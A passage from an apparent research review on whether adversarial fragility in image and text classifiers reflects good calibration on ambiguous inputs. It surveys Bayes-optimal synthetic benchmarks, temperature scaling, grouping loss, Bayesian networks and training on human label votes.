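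That premise suits confident mistakes on clear inputs but works poorly for the jump from 0.55 to 0.01, because the starting prediction is already uncertain. Under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the paper's measures, a prediction of 0.55 can differ from any other by at most 0.24, while its entropy is 0.69. With λ = 1, the score on such an input is therefore negative however much the output changes.

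Their main theorem also has a gap. It bounds the worst-case error by a sum that contains the largest divergence over all allowed changes, then replaces that divergence with the average, S(x). An average can't exceed the maximum, as they note, so the new sum may be too small to bound the error. If one change in a hundred moves the output from 0.55 to 0.01 and the others leave it unchanged, the largest KL divergence is 1.85 and the average is 0.018. Their condition on λ also goes in the wrong direction for this step. S(x) may still be a useful heuristic. On three language tasks, it predicted the model's errors better than agreement among repeated samples did, although they describe their benchmarks only in general terms.

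Results on unattacked images are less encouraging. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied six mild alterations, including small rotations, blur and noise, and scored how steady each prediction was. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen bad case as more suspect than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On unattacked images, steadiness was worse than plain confidence at detecting errors in every model family they tested.

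They explain this through the logits, the raw scores that a network converts to probabilities. With two classes, the gap between the logits is the size of the log-odds. They prove that a label can flip only if this gap is at most √2 times the length of the change in the logits. A flip therefore depends on both the gap, which is already known from the confidence, and how far the logits move. Among clean images with similar gaps, how far the logits moved predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515, where 0.5 is chance.

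The order reversed under attack. At a budget of 2/255, steadiness separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83, while confidence had an AUROC of 0.37. A value below 0.5 means that attacked images tended to get higher confidence than clean ones. A model's confidence is therefore a poor standard for judging its sensitivity when someone has attacked it.

### Image sets with a computable optimum

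None of this proves that a better classifier would have been more robust. People may give steady answers because they miss real differences between the classes. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, avoided human judgement by building image sets for which they could compute the Bayes-optimal classifier.

They split CelebA, a standard collection of celebrity faces, by an attribute such as smiling or wearing glasses. They fitted a mixture of factor analyzers to each group, which describes a class as a collection of normal distributions that each vary widely along a few directions (ten for faces) and very little along all others. They drew pictures from the two fitted models and used those for training and testing. They knew the exact density of each class at every possible picture, so the Bayes-optimal classifier only had to compare the two densities.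 They made twelve such sets of faces and three of handwritten digits (0 against 6, 2 against 7, and 4 against 5). The pictures are a little blurry but realistic. Networks trained on the synthetic faces were only about five percentage points less accurate on real faces than networks trained on real ones.

Their theorems give conditions under which the optimum is robust. In the simplest case, each class is a normal distribution with the same small spread in every direction, and the two means lie a distance d apart. For almost all inputs, no change shorter than d/2 can alter the optimal answer. The same holds for the mixtures if the small variation is equal everywhere and shrinks towards zero. Here d is the shortest distance between the two classes' subspaces. Neither result depends on the number of pixels, which counts against the idea that high-dimensional inputs make fragility inevitable.

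The optimal classifier is vulnerable when one class varies very little in some direction and the other class varies in every direction. For example, suppose both classes have mean zero on a single axis, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 1. The narrow class is a hundred times as dense at zero, so an input there has a 0.99 probability of belonging to it. The two densities are equal at a distance of 0.03, and beyond that the wide class is more likely. The optimal classifier misclassifies only 1.3% of inputs, but almost every member of the narrow class lies within 0.05 of a decision boundary.

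Richardson and Weiss made both kinds of data. They fixed the small variation at a standard deviation of 0.01 in every symmetric set. For the asymmetric sets, they added to each class a component near the average picture with strong noise in every direction. They trained a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, on all fifteen symmetric sets. They also trained two support vector machines, an older method that seeks a boundary with a wide margin. One was linear, and the other used a radial basis function (RBF), which compares a new picture with stored training pictures and gives nearby ones more weight.

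They attacked the network with the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, which searches for the shortest change that alters the answer. For the optimal classifier and the support vector machines, they mainly used a simpler attack that takes small steps along the gradient, and spot checks with the Carlini–Wagner attack gave similar results. They set no limit on the size of the change and measured the average length needed to alter the answer. For faces, changes averaging under 1.5 were almost invisible, while changes of about 3 clearly altered the picture.

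| Symmetric set | Bayes-optimal | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

In all fifteen sets the network was accurate but less robust than the optimum. Its margin was about a quarter of the optimal margin on the faces in the table, and 60 to 70% of it on the digits. Wider and deeper networks and networks trained on up to a million pictures did no better. Adversarial training produced a robust network at only one setting, and that network was significantly less accurate.

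The result for the network is secure because a better attack could only shrink its margin further. Theory supports the optimal classifier's measured margin of 3.3 on the male and female faces, which is close to half the average distance of 6.2 to the nearest subspace of the other class.

The RBF machine has no such support. Its averages cover only successful attacks, and the attack failed on 4 to 26% of test pictures, although with an unlimited budget it should always succeed. Those failures might be very robust pictures or places where the attack found no useful gradient. The machine was also less accurate, averaging about 95% on the synthetic faces, compared with nearly 100% for the network. On real CIFAR-10 pictures, where Richardson and Weiss tested the models on pairs of classes, it again had larger margins but was 7% less accurate than the network. These results support the claim that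 a robust boundary can be learned from the same data, but they don't show that it can be learned without losing accuracy. The main evidence for a defect is the gap between the network and the optimum, which doesn't depend on the RBF machine.

### Why training might favour fragile boundaries

Theoretical work on small networks suggests that the training method can cause the fragility. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that training two-layer networks by gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent, can favour solutions that are fragile on altered versions of the training examples, even when robust solutions exist. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) finds that networks trained on data in well-separated clusters generalise well but remain fragile, although a robust network of the same kind could classify the data correctly.

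*Feature Averaging* (2024) traces the fragility in a similar setting to hidden units that each learn a weighted average of many clusters' features instead of the features of one. In a simplified example, 100 clusters have centres that are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, half labelled positive and half negative. A classifier that adds up the positive centres, subtracts the negative ones and takes the sign of the input's dot product with the result labels every centre correctly, with a margin of 1/√100, or 0.10. A classifier that picks the nearest centre also labels every one correctly, but its margin is 0.71. Averaging makes the margin smaller because an attacker can combine small pushes towards all fifty opposing clusters.

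The fragility in this setting is avoidable. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) shows that gradient flow finds a robust network on such clustered data if the usual activation function is replaced with a polynomial version of it. These theorems cover shallow networks and idealised data, so they are a plausible but unproven explanation of what happened in the experiment with faces.

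### When the optimum is fragile

A defender of the calibration argument can cite the other half of Richardson and Weiss's results. On their asymmetric sets, average changes of 0.9 for male and female faces, 0.8 for smiling and 0.5 for the digits 0 and 6 altered even the Bayes-optimal classifier's answer. The altered faces look unchanged to a person. Fragility alone therefore does not prove that a model is defective, and Richardson and Weiss accept that real photographs may contain such asymmetries.

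The reply also shows a weakness in the test based on people's votes. On an asymmetric set, the true probability changes abruptly over a tiny distance, because faint noise is strong evidence about which class a picture came from. People can't see that noise, so their votes would hardly change, and a classifier that is exactly right would fail the test. A high r is clear evidence of error only if the labels depend on things that people can see.

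Still, the reply only weakly supports the claim that fragility is a sign of good calibration on ambiguous inputs. The optimal classifier is fragile because one class varies more than the other, not because the inputs are ambiguous, and Richardson and Weiss had to add very noisy pictures to create that difference. The reply also doesn't justify the fragility of the networks trained on the symmetric sets, where the optimal boundary was three to four times further from the faces than the one the networks learned.

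Those symmetric sets are also of limited use in the dispute over ambiguous inputs. The Bayes-optimal classifier labels practically all their pictures correctly, so hardly any have close odds. Richardson and Weiss's method could supply such pictures if the two fitted models overlapped. Researchers would then know the exact log-odds for every ambiguous picture and every altered copy, and could compare a network's slope with the true one without asking anyone to vote.

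## The view that calibration and robustness are separate properties

A third view treats calibration and robustness as separate properties, because models with very different confidence can share one decision boundary. A network can be fragile on clear pictures and still have an expected calibration error (ECE) near zero, and a robust network can have a high ECE. If this view is right, one cannot infer either property from the other.

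### Three constructions

A toy problem is enough to prove that calibration and robustness are separate properties. Suppose half of all pictures show cats and half show dogs, and two numbers describe each picture. The first is the animal's shape, which is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. The second is a faint tint that the camera leaves in one corner, either +0.01 or −0.01. The tint is positive for nine in ten cats and negative for nine in ten dogs. The shape determines the label, so no picture is ambiguous.

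A model that ignores the picture and always outputs the base rate, "cat, 50%", has an expected calibration error of zero and no fragile inputs, but it is useless. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, the equivalent model always answers "airplane, 10%". Its robust accuracy is 10%, higher than the 0.0% of the undefended network on the RobustBench leaderboard.

Another model uses only the tint, answering "cat" when it is positive and "dog" when it is negative, always with 90% confidence. It is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is also zero. But a change of just over 0.01 reverses any of its answers. At a radius of 0.02 its robust accuracy is zero, and people find all of its fragile inputs clear.

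The last construction uses temperature scaling, a standard way of adjusting a network's confidence after training. It divides all the logits l by one positive number T, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities:

p(c | x; T) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ exp(l_i / T)

Dividing the logits by a temperature doesn't change which one is largest, so the model predicts the same class for every input, including attacked ones. Each input's distance to the decision boundary and the model's robust accuracy therefore stay the same, but its confidence changes. With two classes, a temperature of 2 halves the log-odds, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1. The tint model's confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.75 while its accuracy stays at 90%, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.15.

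The table adds a model that looks at the shape and answers with 99% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Robust accuracy at radius 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, 50% confidence | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Tint, 90% confidence | 90% | 0 | 0% |
| Tint at T = 2, 75% confidence | 90% | 0.15 | 0% |
| Shape, 99% confidence | 100% | 0.01 | 100% |
| Shape at T = 2, 91% confidence | 100% | 0.09 | 100% |

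Models with near-zero ECE have robust accuracies of 0%, 50% and 100%. An engineer who started from the third row could fully correct the tint model's calibration without making the model any less fragile.

The constructions show only that neither property guarantees the other. The two may still go together in practice. In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found a strong correlation between robustness and ECE among the 1,000 most accurate of 6,466 CIFAR-10 networks, but it mostly disappeared when they included less accurate networks.

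### When miscalibration hides fragility

Temperature scaling cannot change a model's true robust accuracy, but it can change the robust accuracy an evaluator measures. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed this with a language model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They applied a very low temperature, which raised the model's average confidence from 97.1% to almost 100%. They then attacked it with a program that swaps words in a review and uses the model's probabilities to decide which swaps to keep. Accuracy under attack rose from 20% to 59%, although scaling does not change the label the model gives any review.

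The gain comes from weakening the attack's search. When nearly every probability is close to 100%, the search gets almost no signal about which swaps bring the answer closer to flipping. An attacker who can see the logits can avoid this problem by setting the temperature on a copy of the model to restore sensible confidence, searching for altered reviews on that copy, and using them on the original. This method brought accuracy under attack back down to 20%.

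Developers can create the same illusion by accident. Raina and colleagues tested a training method meant to increase robustness and found that its gradient normalisation step made the model almost completely confident. The model's accuracy under attack was 61% before recalibration and 23% after. Comparing ECE with measured robustness across models can therefore make badly calibrated models look more robust when the attacks have merely failed.

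A high temperature during training, by contrast, changes the weights and so can move the decision boundary. A model trained at a temperature of 200 had 31% accuracy under the same attack, compared with 21% for a model trained at the usual temperature. Both figures were measured after recalibration, so the gain appears to be real.

### What pointwise calibration adds

The tint model is calibrated on average, but its confidence is wrong on every picture. Its confidence is too low by 0.1 on the nine tenths of pictures where the tint matches the animal and too high by 0.9 on the rest, and these errors cancel in the ECE.

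Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, describe a way to separate this kind of error from ordinary miscalibration. They start from a proper scoring rule, a measure of error whose expected value is lowest when the model outputs the true probabilities. An example is the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. Its expected value splits into three parts:

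expected score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Calibration loss is the gap between the model's output and the average true probability among inputs that receive that output. Grouping loss is the variation of the true probability among those inputs. Irreducible loss comes from ambiguity. The tint model has an expected Brier score of 0.18, all of which is grouping loss. Temperature scaling at T = 2 raises the score to 0.225 by adding 0.045 of calibration loss, and it does not change the grouping loss.

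Fragility is linked to ambiguity only if the model is pointwise calibrated, which requires both the calibration loss and the grouping loss to be zero. Such a model can be fragile only where η crosses 1/2 within the attacker's radius. The tint model does not meet this requirement, because η is 0 or 1 for every picture and a change of 0.02 does not alter it.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Margins depend only on which side of 1/2 each probability falls. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a classifier that outputs only 0.2 or 0.7, is perfectly calibrated on average, and is always on the same side of 1/2 as the true probability. It is as accurate as any classifier can be and has the same margins as the Bayes-optimal classifier, but its output differs from the true probability at every input. It could output 0.7 both for an input with a true probability of 0.55 and for one with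 a true probability of 0.95, so its confidence doesn't show which input is close to even odds.

ECE does not measure grouping loss. The Brier score includes it but can't establish pointwise calibration either, because the lowest achievable score on a given problem is unknown. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that a score of 0.15 may come from perfect probabilities on a hard problem or poor ones on an easy problem.

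They can estimate a lower limit on the grouping loss by dividing inputs with the same confidence into regions and comparing the outcomes. Suppose a calibrated model gives 0.7 to a group of inputs, but the positive class makes up 60% of one half of the group and 80% of the other. The grouping loss is then at least 0.02. They found such losses in modern vision and language networks, notably on data unlike the training set.

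A low estimate is weaker evidence, because it depends on how the inputs are divided. Splitting the toy pictures by shape would reveal the tint model's entire loss of 0.18, but splitting them by an unrelated property would reveal none of it. Collecting repeated labels for each input, as in CIFAR-10H, is one of the few ways to get closer to the true probabilities.

### Networks built to represent uncertainty

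If better uncertainty estimates also made networks more robust, Bayesian neural networks should be a good place to see the effect. Ordinary training produces one set of weights, whereas a Bayesian network uses a probability distribution over many sets, called the posterior, which gives more weight to those that fit the training data. The network averages the predictions from these sets. When the data don't determine the answer, the predictions can disagree, which makes the average less confident.

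*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) proves that Bayesian neural networks have a form of robustness in a limiting case. Suppose natural pictures fill only a flat sheet within the space of all possible pictures. A network can fit every picture on the sheet and still have predictions that change steeply away from it, because no training example constrains them there. But for any such network, another fits the pictures equally well and has the opposite slope off the sheet, so averaging over the posterior can make these slopes cancel.

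The proof relies on the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network behaves like a Gaussian process, whose average output at x is a weighted sum of similarities K(x, xᵢ) to the training pictures xᵢ. In a simple case the similarity is a function g of the dot product x·xᵢ. If aᵢ are the weights and v is a direction at right angles to the sheet, the slope along v is

Σ aᵢ g′(x·xᵢ)(v·xᵢ) = 0

because v·xᵢ is zero for every training picture.

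Calibration does not constrain a model's predictions in the gaps between natural pictures. The theorem describes a model whose average prediction has zero slope going into those gaps. The prediction still has a slope along the sheet, so an input can still be fragile if η crosses 1/2 there.

The theorem assumes infinite width, the exact posterior and a perfectly flat sheet, and it applies only to gradient-based attacks. It also determines the slope only on the sheet, so predictions may curve away from it. Bortolussi and colleagues note that even a tiny gradient can be enough for an attacker, because some attacks use only its sign.

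They also tested finite networks. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.1 with pixel values from 0 to 1, PGD failed on 86% of test images for a network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), compared with 33% for an ordinary network. HMC draws sets of weights from the posterior and, given enough time, does so exactly. The Bayesian network was less accurate on unaltered digits, at 91% compared with 98%.

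Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, found errors in the code behind this line of work that weakened the attacks. The code averaged the gradients of the separate networks, but attacking their averaged prediction is stronger. It also converted logits to probabilities twice, and very large logits made many gradients vanish numerically. Extreme confidence caused a similar problem for the attack on film reviews. After corrections, a published accuracy of 97% for HMC on MNIST under PGD fell to 2%. They dispute the claim that the experiments support the theorem, but not the theorem itself.

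For their own tests, they trained Bayesian networks with HMC and three approximations that need less computation, the most advanced being function-space variational inference (FSVI). They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and FashionMNIST (clothing pictures in the same format) and a larger ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Each entry below gives accuracy without and with a 40-step PGD attack.

| Data and L-infinity radius | HMC | FSVI | Ordinary network |
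|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.3% → 0.6% | 99.3% → 0.6% | 99.3% → 1.1% |
| FashionMNIST, 0.1 | 92.3% → 6.7% | 92.6% → 5.5% | 92.3% → 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | not tested | 93.5% → 5.2% | 93.5% → 4.7% |

Feng and colleagues used radii on MNIST and FashionMNIST two to three times those in the experiments by Bortolussi and colleagues, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. But Feng and colleagues also tried smaller radii and found no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks at those radii either.

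A Bayesian neural network might still be useful if it became uncertain when attacked. Feng and colleagues tested this on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, using an attack that first changed the model's answer and then lowered its uncertainty. The model rejected the images it was most uncertain about, and they averaged its accuracy on the rest over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and a detector that always rejected clean images first 12.5%. On MNIST, the three approximate methods scored between 18% and 27%. HMC scored 60%, so their conclusion that every method failed is too strong for that case, although HMC fell to 41% on FashionMNIST.

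They also re-examined Smith and Gal's evidence that disagreement among versions of a network helps detect attacks. After they fixed several errors in the code, detection was no better than chance, and disagreement among versions worked no better than total uncertainty.

The third task was to detect data of the wrong kind, such as clothing pictures among digits. The attacker altered only the clothing pictures, to make the model more certain about them. On the same scale, HMC's score fell from 84% to 47%, and the other methods' scores fell to between 15% and 20%. All four methods were then more likely to reject digits than clothing.

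Later work also suggests that the two properties are separate. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) attacked a Bayesian network on MNIST at an L2 radius of 2, and its accuracy fell from 96% to 6%. The same kind of network, trained on a varied mixture of attacks, was still 70% accurate under attack. On clean digits, the first network's probabilities were, if anything, better, with an average log loss of 0.12 against 0.22 for the second, though results varied enough between runs that the difference may be due to chance.

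These experiments are evidence that a method for representing uncertainty does not by itself make a network robust. Ambiguity is a poor explanation for the MNIST results, since few of those digits are hard to read. But the experiments do not refute the argument from pointwise calibration, because none of them checked whether the networks' probabilities matched η. The networks also only approximate the ideal. HMC takes so much computation that Feng and colleagues could run it only on a network with about 100,000 parameters, and they leave open how larger ones would behave.

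### Agreement among equally accurate models

Cavus (2026), in *Mitigating the Multiplicity Burden*, appears to contradict the view that calibration and robustness are separate. The paper reports that calibration makes decisions more stable across models that perform about equally well. Cavus used nine public credit datasets, each with between 1,000 and 251,503 applicants. For each dataset, an automated system trained up to 20 models of different kinds, and Cavus kept those whose AUROC was within 5% of the best. He then calibrated each model's probabilities separately on a fifth of the data and tested the results on another fifth.

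He compared temperature scaling with two more flexible methods. Platt scaling passes the model's output through an S-shaped curve with a fitted slope and offset, and isotonic regression fits a curve whose only constraint is that it never decreases. Both can change labels because they can move the point where a score reaches 1/2.

The outcome measure is the share of the other models whose prediction for an applicant differs from the best model's. For the rarer class, this share averaged about 14% before calibration and under 10% after Platt scaling or isotonic regression. For the common class, it fell almost to zero. The share was highest near the decision threshold, reaching half or more in some data sets.

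Cavus states that temperature scaling preserves decision boundaries, yet reports that it significantly reduced disagreement in both classes. Both can't be true if every model picks the likelier label. A cut-off other than 1/2 would explain the discrepancy. For example, with a cut-off of 0.30 and a temperature of 2, an applicant's score can move from 0.20 to 0.33 and change the decision. In that case, disagreement fell because the same cut-off now corresponded to a different original score, which could happen even if the probabilities became no more accurate.

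Another possible explanation for the other two methods is that the models agree simply because they all put nearly everyone in the common class. In the most unbalanced set, that class outnumbers the rare one by 20 to 1, so calibrated probabilities for the rare class will seldom exceed 1/2. Such models would be stable but of little use, like the base-rate model. Accuracy after calibration could settle this, but the reported results cover only disagreement and confidence. Cavus does not claim that ECE or similar metrics improved, and presents the findings as associations.

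Even if the result were secure, it would concern a different kind of stability from adversarial robustness, because the study did not alter any applicant's record. It compares several decision boundaries at one input, while a margin is the distance from an input to one boundary. Twenty copies of the tint model would agree about every picture, but the same change of just over 0.01 would reverse all their answers.

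## Are easily attacked inputs well calibrated?

Constructed examples show that calibration and robustness don't have to occur together, but not whether they do in trained networks. To test this, Qin and colleagues grouped test pictures by how easily an attack could change a network's answer, then checked whether the network's confidence matched its accuracy in each group.

### Confidence by distance from the boundary

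The study used three networks with ordinary training: a ResNet-29 on CIFAR-10 with 91.4% accuracy, a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 with 79.2%, and a ResNet-101 on ImageNet with 77.7%. For every test picture, the Carlini–Wagner attack found a change that altered the network's answer, and the L2 length of that change served as the picture's margin. The study ranked the pictures by margin and split them into ten equal groups, with 1,000 pictures per group for each CIFAR set and 2,500 for ImageNet. It used the attack only for this ranking and measured accuracy and confidence on the unaltered pictures.

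Accuracy and confidence both rose with the margin on all three datasets. The networks were less confident on the pictures that were easiest to attack, as the calibration argument predicts, but their average confidence still exceeded their accuracy in every group. The most fragile groups generally had the largest ECE, and the most robust groups had an ECE close to zero.

Sorting by margin makes this a stricter test than a single ECE for the whole test set. A picture's margin depends only on the picture and the network, so if a network were calibrated pointwise, its average confidence would match its accuracy in every group, apart from chance variation. In these networks the two don't match, and the mismatch is clearest near the boundary, where they would have to match for the calibration argument to hold.

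The ECE somewhat exaggerates the contrast. In a bucket of 100 pictures with a true accuracy of 60%, chance alone makes the observed accuracy differ from the true accuracy by about 4 points on average, while at 99% the typical difference is under 1 point. The ECE adds up these differences regardless of direction, so even a perfectly calibrated network would have a higher ECE in its fragile groups. The difference between average confidence and accuracy does not have this bias, and it also shows overconfidence.

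The general trend held on ImageNet, but even the least robust group of inputs was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues speculate that ImageNet's larger training set reduced overfitting.

They also trained each network five times from different random starts and found that the predicted probabilities for fragile pictures varied much more between runs. By Smith and Gal's reasoning, this disagreement suggests something besides ambiguity is involved. But overconfident networks might also disagree about an ambiguous picture, with some giving 95% for "cat" and others 95% for "dog".

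The low accuracy in the fragile groups doesn't show whether fragility reflects good calibration or a defect, since either close odds or a network that misreads clear pictures would produce it. The overconfidence is evidence of a defect, because the CIFAR networks' stated confidence is probably too high when the margin is small.

The results also fit the view that robustness and calibration are separate properties. In later tests on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling, which cannot change any margin, cut a network's ECE from 2.49% to 0.80%. The groups are also robust only relative to one another. Undefended networks do so badly at 8/255 that perturbations of that size could probably change the prediction for most pictures even in the robust groups, where the ECE was near zero.

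### Softening the labels of fragile pictures

Qin and colleagues used the pattern to build a training method called adversarial robustness based adaptive label smoothing (AR-AdaLS). Ordinary label smoothing lowers the training target for the correct class slightly below 1 and spreads the remainder evenly over the other classes. AR-AdaLS sets the amount of smoothing separately for each level of robustness.

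The method first attacks the training pictures and sorts them into ten groups by margin. It does the same with a validation set, which the network does not train on. Every training target for the correct class starts at 1. After each pass through the training data, the method compares confidence with accuracy in each validation group and adjusts the target t of the matching training group:

new t = old t − α × (confidence − accuracy)

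The learning rate α controls how fast the target changes. If the network is overconfident on a group, the target falls, and training lowers the network's confidence on such pictures. If it is underconfident, the target rises again, up to a maximum of 1. With α = 0.005, the value for CIFAR-10, a constant gap of 0.10 would lower the target from 1 to 0.90 over 200 passes, leaving each of the other nine classes with a target of about 0.011.

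Sorting by confidence would take less computation than sorting by margin, but only the margins separate the training pictures, because a network's confidence on its own training pictures is nearly always close to 100%. The table gives the ECE in percent, and its last two columns are averages over many kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted ImageNet |
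|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.49 | 6.11 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| Label smoothing | 1.07 | 2.76 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Adaptive smoothing, one group | 1.23 | 2.65 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| AR-AdaLS, ten groups | 0.64 | 2.27 | 6.4 | 6.9 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the method sorts pictures by margin. Sorting lowered the ECE in every column and hardly changed accuracy, so the margin carries information about miscalibration that a single smoothing level doesn't capture. Averaging several ordinary networks, with no attack involved, also improves calibration. It gave ECEs of 0.90, 2.21, 6.5 and 4.2 on the same four tests, which is better than AR-AdaLS on CIFAR-100 and corrupted ImageNet.

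The reported gains are in calibration and agreement between runs, not in robust accuracy. They show that knowing which images are easily attacked helps correct a model's confidence, but they are not evidence that this correction makes the images harder to attack.

The softened targets also do not estimate the label distribution. For the blurred cat, AR-AdaLS gives "truck" the same share as "dog". It also gives an ambiguous picture and a clear one the same target if they fall in the same group. Human votes can show which other labels are plausible for a picture and how ambiguous it is.

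### Training on people's votes

Peterson and colleagues tested whether training on human uncertainty makes networks harder to attack. They trained eight types of network on the 50,000 standard CIFAR-10 training pictures, then trained them further on 9,000 of the 10,000 pictures in CIFAR-10H. For these pictures, one version of each network learned from the recorded labels and the other from the distribution of human votes. They repeated this ten times, holding out a different 1,000 pictures each time.

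Training on votes brought the networks' predictions closer to people's, as measured by cross-entropy, which is lower when a network gives more probability to the labels people chose. For VGG, an older type of network, cross-entropy on held-out votes was 0.54 after further training on recorded labels and 0.34 after training on votes. In a separate experiment that skipped the first stage of training, networks trained on votes were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right. This is a sign of better calibration, although the paper does not report ECE.

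The main attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel value once, by the full allowed amount, in the direction that increases the loss. The limit was 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 limit. Averaged over the eight networks, accuracy under attack was 20.8% with recorded labels and 24.5% with votes. Accuracy rose from 24% to 35% for a Wide ResNet, but fell from 22% to 19% for PyramidNet and stayed at 39% for Shake-Shake, the most robust of the eight.

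Cross-entropy against the recorded labels fell much further under attack, from an average of 5.65 to 2.83. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 could produce a similar drop without making the network any more robust. When a network is confidently wrong, its cross-entropy is roughly the gap between the logits of the wrong class and the true one, and the division halves that gap.

Training on votes gave almost no protection against PGD, the stronger attack that Peterson and colleagues used. PGD reduced accuracy to 0% for the networks trained on recorded labels and to 1% for those trained on votes. Peterson and colleagues stress that the loss rose more slowly for the networks trained on votes, so attacking them took more effort. But the larger benefit appeared only under a one-step attack, which is weak by today's standard of AutoAttack or an attack designed for the particular defence.

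The small gain under FGSM also needs caution because low confidence can make an attack less effective without making the model more robust. Raina and colleagues found that their underconfident language model looked more robust than it was. Ordinary recalibration did not correct this, so they had to search for the temperature that made the attack most effective.

The experiment suggests that ambiguity does not explain most fragility. Peterson and colleagues report that about 30% of the pictures account for most of the human uncertainty. The networks' predictions moved closer to people's label distributions, yet PGD still caused errors on almost every picture, including the many that people found easy. The networks still fell short of full pointwise calibration, however, and one that matched human votes perfectly might behave differently.

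A 2026 version of the soft-label study by Singh and colleagues supports the first half of this result. They trained a small classifier on top of a frozen pretrained image network, using 1,103 CIFAR-10H pictures chosen to cover a wide range of human disagreement. Training on the annotators' votes instead of majority labels reduced the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the votes from 0.596 to 0.406. It also raised the correlation between the model's entropy and the annotators' entropy from 0.35 to 0.49, while accuracy stayed at about 78%.

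They report an average reduction in divergence of 32% across three datasets, but in their results only the image dataset shows a reduction that large. The reductions on the two language tasks are 13% and 16%, which makes the average about 20%. They also list improved robustness as a benefit, but by this they mean that the models could train for longer without overfitting, and they did not test the models against adversarial attacks.

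### Adversarial training makes models cautious

Adversarial training is designed to make models robust, and any effect on calibration is a by-product. Models robust to L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 are usually underconfident. Croce and colleagues found that their ECE on unaltered pictures averaged 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary network, and one robust model reached 70%. Calibrating most of them required a temperature below 1, which raises confidence. Temperature rescaling closed much of the gap with the ordinary network, but not all of it.

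The example with two overlapping normal distributions shows how this can happen. When a model is trained on copies attacked at a radius of 0.5, the classes in its training data are centred on +0.5 and −0.5, so the log-odds that fit best are x instead of the true 2x.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2x | x |
| Decision boundary | 0 | 0 |
| Output where η = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
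| Accuracy | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Average confidence | 84.1% | 73.5% |
| Accuracy under attack | 69.1% | 69.1% |

The adversarially trained model has an ECE of about 0.11, which a temperature of 0.5 would remove. Adversarial training did not make the model more robust, because the boundary from ordinary training was already the best possible. With photographs, adversarial training does move the boundary and greatly increases robust accuracy, but it still tends to lower confidence because the model learns probabilities suited to attacked pictures and then applies them to untouched ones.

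A smaller training radius should therefore do less harm, and the available figures support this. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) used small radii. L-infinity training made a ResNet-18 less confident, which raised its ECE on clean CIFAR-10 pictures only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The lower confidence helped on corrupted pictures, where ordinary networks are badly overconfident, and the ECE fell from 16.6% to 10.8%.

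Calibration also depends on the type of attack used in training. Croce and colleagues found that models trained against L2 attacks could be better calibrated than ordinary ones before temperature scaling, but not once every model used its best temperature. Qin and colleagues tested a variant of adversarial training that teaches a network to be less confident on attacked images. Its ECE on CIFAR-10 was 2.37%, about the same as with ordinary training, but on CIFAR-100 it was 7.95%, compared with 6.11% for ordinary training.

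Results from Grabinski and colleagues seem to contradict this. They report an average ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.19 for robust models and 0.67 for their ordinary counterparts. The first figure is close to the leaderboard's 21%. The second is very hard to accept. Ordinary networks classify more than nine in ten of these images correctly and are usually very confident, so their accuracy and confidence cannot differ by anywhere near 67 points. A value of 0.67 would be plausible as their average confidence when wrong, and perhaps the calculation measured something closer to that.

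Grabinski and colleagues' other findings do not depend on this number. The robust models were consistently less confident in their mistakes. On clean pictures, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in both kinds of model, but under PGD it still did so only in the robust models. They conclude that adversarially trained models are not better calibrated in general.

### Training for both properties

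More recent methods try to improve robustness and calibration together. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a model that labels a picture by comparing it with a written description of each class. They attacked it on 16 datasets with changes of at most 1/255. On most of them, both accuracy and the entropy of the predictions fell, so the model became more certain as it became less accurate, whereas ambiguity alone would have left it unsure.

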